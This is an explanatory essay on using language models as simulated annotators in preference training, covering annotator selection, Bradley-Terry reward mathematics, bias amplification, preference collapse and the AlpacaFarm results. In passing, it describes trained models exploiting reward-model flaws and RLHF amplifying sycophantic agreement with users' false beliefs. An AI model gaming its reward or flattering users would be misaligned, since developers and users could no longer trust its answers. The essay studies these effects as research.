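# Language models as simulated human annotators: whose opinions they carry and whether models trained on them can be trusted

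## How language models came to stand in for human annotators

A simulated annotator is a language model that supplies labels a human annotator would otherwise have supplied. Usually the model reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Companies and universities that build AI assistants collect thousands of these judgments, and lately millions, to train other models and to decide whether a new model improves on an old one. People did this work first, and simulated annotators later took over their role in a procedure built around human labels.

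### From base model to assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a language model that has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to follow instructions. A base model continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with an assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms. The training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

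OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions, set the pattern for training language models on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst, so each ranking contained six to 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison yields a preference label, a record that an annotator judged one of two answers to the same prompt better. OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any person reading them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm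 shifted the language model towards answers that scored well.

Why comparisons, when a contractor could write the ideal answer or give a mark out of ten? People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out. The difficulty is then to turn comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the probability that an annotator prefers A:

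$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that 73 in 100 annotators would prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same result, because only the gap counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so here the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring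 Ramaphosa and would be 1.31 for one favoring Zuma.

The score depends on the prompt and the answer. The formula has no term for the annotator who made the comparison, so training treats disagreements between annotators as random variation around one shared scale.

In the final optimisation, the developer trains the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version trained on example answers. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference labels, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. In both methods, the labels determine which answers the model is trained to favour.

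### The people who supplied the labels

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and did not try to sample the public. It tested how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a rough cut-off of 75% for each. It also considered how well candidates answered delicate prompts and which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise. The people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT had therefore been chosen partly because they tended to agree with the researchers.

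Nineteen of the 40 annotators answered a voluntary survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Nineteen replies are weak evidence even about a team of 40, but they show how much about the annotators the phrase "human feedback" can leave out. Two years earlier, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had used a team that leaned White and American, according to a survey of 21 of its members.

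The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every comparison were equally contested and annotators judged independently, that rate would mean about 84% of annotators favoured one answer and 16% the other, so a single annotator would give the minority's verdict about one time in six. Real comparisons are not equally contested, so the split must be closer to even on some of them. OpenAI could seldom tell which ones because, to limit costs, it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor.

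To check whether these preferences were peculiar to the team, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and did not use their labels for training. Members of this group agreed with one another slightly more often than the original team did (77.3%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on labels from four-fifths of the contractors also predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth nearly as well as those of the contractors they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). These results are decent evidence that people who do this kind of work for these vendors have similar preferences, but little evidence about anyone else's.

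The preferences came from the researchers and OpenAI's customers as well as the contractors. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned the model to a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, and did not claim that this was the right group.

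### Cost and the move to AI feedback

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer who changes the objective needs new ones. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which kept human labels for helpfulness but took all its labels for harmlessness from a language model. The model compared answers against about ten written principles. Besides wanting to save time, the researchers expected AI systems to become too capable for people to check unaided. They also argued that anyone can read ten principles, but nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. They noted that human feedback was already partly automated, since a reward model, rather than a person, supplies the scores during reinforcement learning. Lambert credits this work with starting the wider practice of AI feedback, in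 which a developer trains a model using preference labels or scores produced by a language model.

Academic groups turned to simulated annotators because they could not afford human ones. When Stanford CRFM, the university's centre for research on large AI models, announced the simulator AlpacaFarm in May 2023, it argued that collecting human feedback could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, while the simulator took 24 hours and cost $200. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to several of OpenAI's models. For training, they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The annotators they imitated were 16 crowd-workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, chosen from 34 because they agreed with an author's own labels more than 70% of the time. Before flipping any labels, the researchers found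 that the simulated pool matched the crowd's majority about as often as another crowd-worker did.

Later the same year *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) priced AI labels for a summarisation task at less than a tenth of human ones. The gap has since widened, judging by Lambert's figures and by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*

| Estimate | One human label | One AI label |
|---|---|---|
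| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | $0.30 | $0.006 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Lambert, for 2026 | $1 to more than $10 | under $0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.01 to $0.02 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row includes the cost of generating the conversation as well as the label.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open base models on either human or synthetic data at equal budgets. A thousand dollars paid for 769 human examples or close to 100,000 synthetic ones. On helpfulness, synthetic data delivered most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Models trained on the best human data set stayed near their starting point up to $1,000, but at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three base models. On summarisation, human data never caught up. These results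 favour synthetic data for a developer with little money, but two features of the design limit what they show about labels. First, the synthetic data contained newly written answers as well as AI verdicts, so better answers may account for part of the gain. Second, a language model judged which answers won, although it agreed with each of two researchers about as often as they agreed with each other in a check of 50 comparisons per task.

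By 2025 AI labelling had reached a scale that no human team could match. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Language models supplied nearly all of the labels, under human guidance. People labelled a small "gold" set under a strict protocol that let them consult search engines and language models, provided they made the final judgment themselves. A group of language models labelled the far larger "silver" set, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as a guide. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained the reward model on the silver labels and used the gold labels to test it and find its weak spots. Human annotation ended after about a million pairs, and language models and the reward model sorted the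 rest. One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

Some work uses no human labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an openly available reasoning model as its "gold-standard judge". A judge is a simulated annotator that compares or scores the answers of language models. This one labels the data used to train smaller judges, and it also grades the models trained with those judges. The experiment is well controlled as a result, but its only standard of quality is the first model's judgments. Developers have also begun to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for answers to a single prompt. A language model often writes the rubric, and a judge then applies it during training.

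Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim about noise is easy to accept, but bias can only be low relative to some group, and the InstructGPT contractors were a particular group, screened for agreement with a smaller one. A safer interpretation is that errors scattered across 40 people partly cancel, while one model's habit recurs in every label it produces.

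### A majority, a person or a rule

Whether a simulated annotator is accurate depends on what it is meant to reproduce. AlpacaFarm compared its simulated annotators with the majority vote of three crowd-workers. A developer might instead want the judgment of a particular group, such as older users, or of a single customer. The target may also be the judgment that a written rule requires, as in Constitutional AI, regardless of how many people would agree with it. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, can be used for all three, since it allows comparisons between demographic groups of raters and includes separate questions on whether an answer broke a safety policy.

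The targets can differ on a single prompt. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from an assistant's answers to contested questions. One prompt read "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". After clashing criteria were removed, those with the highest average ratings were a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, some helpful analogies and a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality. This summary left out other criteria from the full list, including one that the answer should give the Islamic context that explains the practice and another that it should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. A relevant section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, includes the sentence "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum."

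Three answers could be equally neutral and well sourced but differ in what they cover. The first lists only the economic advantages. The second adds a paragraph on what the practice means for women. The third instead adds an explanation of the practice's religious background. An annotator imitating the crowd's dominant view should pick the second. One imitating a participant who cared most about the Islamic context should pick the third. One applying the quoted sentence literally could well pick the first, since that is what the user requested. All three annotators would be doing their job correctly but would produce three different preference labels.

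It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the study that supplied CoVal's prompts, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank answers by the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'. They agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may not be due to the Spec itself. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec, and that the sentence about the opinion spectrum allows several readings. A model that annotates by a written rule still applies its own opinions where the rule is open to interpretation.

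A developer who replaces human annotators with a model therefore faces three questions. Whose views do the labels reflect when no identifiable group of people produced them? How do those views pass through reward models and further training into the assistants people use? And how far can anyone trust an assistant when a language model both supplied its training labels and judged it good enough to release?

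## What a biased label does to training, in theory

If a simulated annotator slightly favours one kind of answer, an assistant trained on its labels may favour that kind to the same degree, much more strongly, or not at all. Two formulas explain most of the difference between these outcomes. The Bradley-Terry formula turns percentages of labels into scores, and the other formula describes how a model's answers change when training rewards it with those scores.

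### Random error and bias

Random error has nothing to do with the content of an answer. A contractor clicks the wrong button, or a language model that samples its verdicts happens to pick the other answer this time. Bias recurs whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as length or a political slant. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score that a reward model learns from n simulated labels is roughly

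$$\hat r_n(x,y) = r_{\text{intended}}(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon_n(x,y)$$

Here r_intended is the score that labels from the intended annotators would imply, b is the simulated annotator's bias, and ε_n is the random error remaining after n labels.

Suppose 60% of the intended annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but the simulated annotator picks A 70% of the time. In a sample of 100 labels, the share for A will typically be within about five percentage points of 70%, and in a sample of 10,000, within about half a point. This random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Liu, Shi and Sun give the same rate for fitted scores, provided the preference formula is correct. The ten-point gap between 70% and 60% stays the same however many labels are collected, so extra labels make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

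Averaging also requires errors to be independent. If a language model always returns the same verdict on a given comparison, asking it again adds no information. An odd turn of phrase that causes one wrong verdict will probably cause others throughout the data set, so the error belongs in the bias term, b.

Even random errors distort the measured preferences. If annotators give the opposite label a quarter of the time, a 60% preference appears in the data as 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Every percentage moves halfway towards 50%, so the gaps between scores narrow, but the preferred answer still scores higher.

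People have biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's own state can bias labels, and that the reward model absorbs this bias and training then amplifies it. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### From scores to a trained model

Reward training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, multiplied by 1/β. A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure to score well. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse of β here.)

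At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from answer B to answer A can no longer help. The move would gain r_A − r_B in score. It would cost 1/β times the difference between log(P(A)/P_base(A)) and log(P(B)/P_base(B)). Setting the gain equal to the cost for every pair of answers gives the solution:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

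P_base is the probability of the answer before reward training. The starting model has usually already been trained on example answers, but it can keep the base model's leanings, and the algebra is the same.

For two answers, the formula becomes simpler still. Under Bradley-Terry, e raised to the score gap is the odds in the labels, meaning the share that chose A divided by the share that chose B. Therefore

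$$\text{trained odds} = \text{base odds} \times (\text{label odds})^{\beta}$$

The base model's preferences carry over through the base odds, however fair the reward. If annotators split evenly, the label odds are 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so the trained model keeps its original preference. If 60% prefer A but the base model writes B nine times as often, training with β = 5 raises A's share of the two answers to only about 46%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this happens even with a perfect reward model. The trained odds are guaranteed to match the label odds only if β is 1 and the base model is neutral between the answers. Using another penalty from the same mathematical family does not remove the problem.

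Skipping the reward model does not remove the bias either. Liu, Shi and Sun derive the training objective introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from that solution, so with ideal data and training the direct method reaches the same result.

The label bias can also favour the same answers as the base model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in which human annotators favour familiar text, which is roughly the text a base model assigns high probability. If the bias adds c × log P_base(y) to the score, the base probability in the solution rises to the power 1 + βc. With c = 0.1 and β = 5, that power is 1.5. If the base model picks one of two equally good answers 75% of the time, the trained model would then pick it 84% of the time. A simulated annotator is also trained to predict text, so it could plausibly have the same bias, though the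 algebra cannot show that it does.

### A worked example

For example, a base model might be equally likely to write either of two answers and then be trained with β = 5. This is a moderate value, because the penalties that Xiao and colleagues tried correspond to β of 1, 2 and 10.

| Labels | Share choosing A | Odds | Score gap | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended annotators | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 88% |
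| Simulated annotator biased towards A | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Intended labels, a quarter flipped at random | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 73% |
| A different question, intended annotators | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 | 27% |
| The same question, biased towards A | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 73% |

When unbiased labels favor answer A 60% of the time, the trained model gives A 88% of the time. This is amplification, meaning that the model leans further to one side than its labels do. The ten-point bias toward A cuts answer B from 12% of outputs to about 1%. Random label flips weaken the model's preference instead.

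A bias does most harm where opinion is close to even. Moving the share of labels favoring A from 45% to 55% takes about the same bias, measured as a score gap, as moving it from 60% to 70% (0.40 against 0.44). But the first shift changes which answer the labels favor, and the model goes from writing A about a quarter of the time to about three-quarters of the time. A developer would most want to avoid this on contested questions.

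The third and fifth rows have identical labels. A developer who sees 55% cannot tell whether the intended annotators prefer A and some labels are noisy, or they prefer B and the labels are biased. To find out, the developer would need labels from the intended annotators, because more labels from the same simulated annotator would not distinguish the two cases.

An annotator that usually agrees with the majority can still badly distort the score gap. If it reproduced the majority verdict on every comparison, it would label A the winner 100% of the time in the first row, and the score gap that best fits those labels is infinite. In practice other constraints keep the gap finite, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the labels near the extremes. Raising A's share of wins from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness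 of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) examined two public reward models and found that probabilities near the extremes were not uncommon.

A model can write far more than two answers, and the question is usually about a trait that many of them share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for agreement with a user's false belief. If p is the share of the base model's answers that have the trait, training changes that share by

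$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among answers with the trait, m₀ is the same average among answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the base model almost never shows the trait, or almost always does, p(1 − p) is close to zero and a biased reward changes little unless the scores differ enormously. With weak pressure, the direction depends on which group has the higher average score. With strong pressure, a few answers with very high scores can dominate and reverse it.

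Shapira and colleagues also prove that unlimited data would not help. If annotators favour agreeing answers over correcting ones, measured by the average log-odds of their preference across pairs of such answers, a reward model that fits their preferences exactly will too. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. This requires someone to have thought to look for the trait and to have a reliable way of detecting it.

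Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as evidence for using feedback from written rules or from models, because such feedback would not pass on human annotators' biases. This reasoning holds for biases that only people have. But the proof does not assume that the annotator is human, so a simulated annotator's biases would reach the trained model in the same way.

### Disagreement that the data do not record

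So far each comparison has had one true percentage, but very different situations can produce the same percentage. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is the criterion used for each label, when a developer pools labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators also has hidden context if the reward model's input does not include which of them supplied each label.

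In one hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot is trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

Their main theorem shows that in such cases the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the set (a comparison with itself counts as one half). The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

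One of their proofs contains a small case, restated here for ten users. The numbers are how much each user benefits from each of three answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six users | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three users | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One user | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Answer A has by far the highest average benefit, and it beats each of the others by six votes to four. But B beats C by nine votes to one, so fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives B the highest reward, about 0.15 above A's. With β = 5 and equal base probabilities, the trained model would write B about twice as often as A.

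If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers are in the data, and in practice the developer chooses the models that write them. Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six users who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that uses only comparisons must rank the two answers the same way in both, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one population.

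Average benefit may not be the right target either. Averaging makes sense only if benefits to different people are comparable. It also gives great weight to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, whereas Borda counts limit that weight.

Random error is mostly harmless here as well. If the hidden influences are independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted reward still ranks answers by average benefit, under mild conditions. Random flips also don't change the Borda ranking, because they move every count halfway towards one half.

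As a fix, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. GPT-3.5 had supplied half of the labels so that the prompt would not reveal the criterion. The test set was 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. When answers were ranked by the low end of each range, the new model did so in 13%, and it predicted helpfulness labels almost as well (66% against 68%). The method relies on conflicts between labels. A simulated annotator with a steady bias produces labels that agree with one another, so the method would miss its bias.

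### When the majority crowds out the minority

Without any penalty, a model maximizes its reward by always giving the top-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues give the example of annotators who split 51% to 49%. An accurate reward model scores the majority's answer slightly higher, and the trained model then never gives the other one. They call this loss of minority views preference collapse. As the penalty weakens, the model approaches the same result. If the base model gives both answers equal probability, a 51% preference becomes 55% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 100.

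Collapse can also come from the base model. If the base model gives one of two answers almost no probability, multiplying by the reward factor cannot restore it. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the models' relative probabilities before reward training were mostly close to 0 or 1. The reward models' preferences over the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

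Part of this result is probably an effect of length, which Xiao and colleagues also suggest as a likely cause. A model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less likely. A view can also be worded in many ways, so a model may express it often even if any one wording has a tiny probability. Xiao and colleagues measured pairs of texts, so their results do not show how often any group's opinion disappears.

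Their repair, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with one based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over answers. The model maximises the average of r(x,y) − log P(y | x), and the solution is

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The solution no longer contains P_base or β. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, then when the model writes one of the two, it writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty achieves this, apart from variants that add terms with no effect on the solution. They intend it for matters of opinion, because on a factual question, such as a date, the model would give a wrong answer as often as annotators preferred it.

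Used alone, the method damaged the models' language. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is higher for improbable or unnatural text, rose from about 7 to 2,344. The base model's probabilities had been keeping gibberish out, and a reward model that was never trained on gibberish cannot be relied on to score it low. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the usual penalty to answers that were improbable under the base model and the new one to the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. However, answers more than doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method was designed to spread probability more widely.

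Preference matching removes the amplification but keeps the bias. In the worked example, a simulated annotator that picks A 70% of the time would produce a model that writes A 70% of the time instead of 99%. That is much closer to the intended 60%, but collecting more labels would not close the gap.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

The results above assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that finds the exact optimum. Developers have none of these. They often collect only one label per comparison, so random errors cancel only if the reward model generalises across comparisons. That generalisation can also spread a bias from the prompts where it arose to prompts that nobody labelled.

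The Bradley-Terry formula may also misdescribe how annotators choose. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues show that their conclusion about direction still holds when the bias is large compared with the formula's average error, but when the bias is small, the effect could go in either direction.

Developers also seldom train to the optimum. Stopping early leaves a model between its starting point and the formula's solution, so the model would reach the worked example's 99% only if training ran to the end. The example also omits answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes a related weakness in direct methods, whose implied scores are unreliable for answers to which the starting model assigns low probability. Some training uses no preference labels. *A Technical Survey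 of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the growing use of automatic checkers for mathematics and code, where the reward does not depend directly on an annotator's taste.

For these reasons, the theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Shapira and colleagues found that, for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models scored agreeing with a user's mistake higher on average than correcting it. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

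Training can also fail in a way the formulas do not describe. *ECHO* (2026) studied direct preference training on models from 17 base-model lineages and found that a model's writing can collapse while it still ranks unseen pairs of answers correctly. The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that affected preferred and rejected answers alike. Training barely penalises such a shift because its objective is built on comparing the two answers. Across training runs, models that ranked answers more accurately tended to score lower with an outside judge (a correlation of −0.78). A developer who checked only how well the model predicted the labels would have missed the decline in its writing.

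## Studies that compare simulated labels with human labels

To measure a simulated annotator's bias, a developer has to compare its labels with human labels. Most studies make only this comparison, but AlpacaFarm, the 2023 paper on Stanford's simulator of the same name, also trained models on both kinds of label and had people judge the results. Its models are long out of date, but the study still illustrates how a simulated annotator can match people on one measure and differ from them on another.

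### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether someone comparing training methods with cheap simulated labels would reach the same conclusions as someone who paid people for labels. Five of their 13 simulated annotators ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers varied the format of the prompts and the number of examples, and they asked GPT-4 to prefer long answers in one prompt and short answers in another. They shuffled the order of each pair because the models tended to pick whichever answer came first.

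The researchers started with LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta that had already been trained on 10,000 example answers. It wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowd-workers and the simulated pool labelled the pairs separately. The researchers then applied several training methods to each set of labels. A model's win rate is the share of 805 test instructions on which annotators preferred its answer to Davinci003's. In the table, the simulated pool judged the models in the first column and crowd-workers judged those in the second. Any model trained on preference labels was judged by the same group that supplied those labels.

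| System | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 47% | 55% |
| Highest-scoring of 1,024 answers | 45% | 51% |
| Imitation of high-scoring answers | 42% | 46% |
| 52,000 example answers, no preference labels | 39% | 41% |
| 10,000 example answers (the starting model) | 37% | 44% |
| Imitation of the preferred answer in each pair | 37% | 38% |
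| Davinci001 | 24% | 33% |
| LLaMA 7B, base model | 11% | 7% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation is high partly because some cases are easy. Almost any annotator would rank GPT-4 first and a base model with no further training last. Among only the models that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94.

Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places between the human and simulated rankings. People preferred the model trained on 10,000 examples to the one trained on 52,000, while the simulation ranked them the other way round. People also put the reinforcement-learning model slightly above ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), while the simulation put ChatGPT far ahead (61.4% against 46.8%). Dubois and colleagues call neither a major mistake, because nobody would expect a small LLaMA model to beat ChatGPT. They had told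 ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and both people and simulated annotators favoured longer ones. But in defending the result this way, they accept the simulation's ranking over that of the people it was built to imitate. The simulation also gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT eight or nine points more than people did, and every simulated annotator was itself an OpenAI model.

### Why the more faithful simulation trained a worse model

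Without the random flips in a quarter of its training labels, the simulation did not reproduce the over-optimisation that happens with human labels. As training on human labels pushed the reward higher, win rates rose for a while and then fell, because the model had started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell, so a researcher would have concluded that it was safe to keep training. The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that reproduced the decline.

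The flips also made the simulated crowd about as inconsistent as the real one. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time. The rate was 43% for the simulated crowd with flips, 26% without them, and 10% for GPT-4 on its own.

Dubois and colleagues then asked how well the labels would serve for training an assistant that people would use. Crowd-workers judged all four models:

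| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Human | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated pool with a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |

The simulation that best reproduced human behaviour was therefore a poor source of labels for training a product, though its labels are useful for studying how training goes wrong. Its random flips halved the gap between the shares of labels favouring each answer. A reward model could still learn the same ranking of answers, but it would need roughly four times as many labels. With only 10,000 comparisons, the reward model made more mistakes, and training exploited them.

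The five-point lead of human labels over GPT-4's is uncertain. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the comparison uses only one selected model for each kind of label. More importantly, the crowd-workers who judged the models came from the same small pool that had supplied the human training labels, so a model trained on that pool's preferences had an advantage it might not have had with other judges. The instructions were also simple, and each needed only one reply.

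### How good is the human yardstick?

In AlpacaFarm's most quoted result, the pool of simulated annotators, before any labels were flipped, agreed with the majority of three crowd-workers on 65% of comparisons. A fourth crowd-worker agreed with that majority on 66%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt did so on 68%. Random guessing would give 50%.

A typical crowd-worker scored 66%, which is not necessarily the highest possible score. An annotator that always chose the answer most of the crowd favoured could do better, depending on how the disagreement was spread. If the crowd split about 74 to 26 on every comparison, a typical worker would score 66% and this ideal annotator 83%. If about a third of the comparisons had an obvious winner and the crowd was evenly split on the rest, even the ideal annotator would score 66%. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine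 whether the simulated pool was close to perfect or well short of it.

The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish random error from bias. A hasty crowd worker and a model with a consistent bias could both score about 66%, but only the crowd worker's errors would mostly cancel out over many labels.

The 16 crowd workers were not a neutral sample either. The researchers chose them using 25 test questions on which most of the five student authors had agreed, so "agreement with humans" was partly agreement with people who shared the students' taste. They later compared each worker with GPT-4 and dropped one who agreed with it only about half the time. Random clicking would produce about the same rate, so the decision was reasonable, but it meant that the human labels were selected partly for agreement with a language model.

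Human labels can also contain a model's judgment more directly. Annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, were allowed to consult language models. Crowd-workers paid by the comparison have an incentive to do the same without permission, and a copied label looks like any other. Copying makes a simulated annotator appear more accurate than it is. If people and a model really agree on 66% of comparisons, but a fifth of the "human" labels are copied from that model, measured agreement rises to about 73%.

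### Newer models

Later studies often report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.3 if the first and second answers each won half the time.

Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggested changes to a website would be useful. Its kappa with the majority verdict of three doctoral students was 0.40, rising to 0.48 after they added a sentence telling it to be more conservative. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The students' own kappa was 0.72, so Chowdhury and colleagues put GPT-5.5 at 82% of the human ceiling.

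However, the students reached only 0.38 when working alone, and 0.72 after debating their disagreements and changing nine labels. GPT-5.5 does worse than people who have discussed a case, but it may well be more reliable than one person working alone, which is the way developers usually have people label preferences. The test had only 43 suggestions, so none of these figures is precise.

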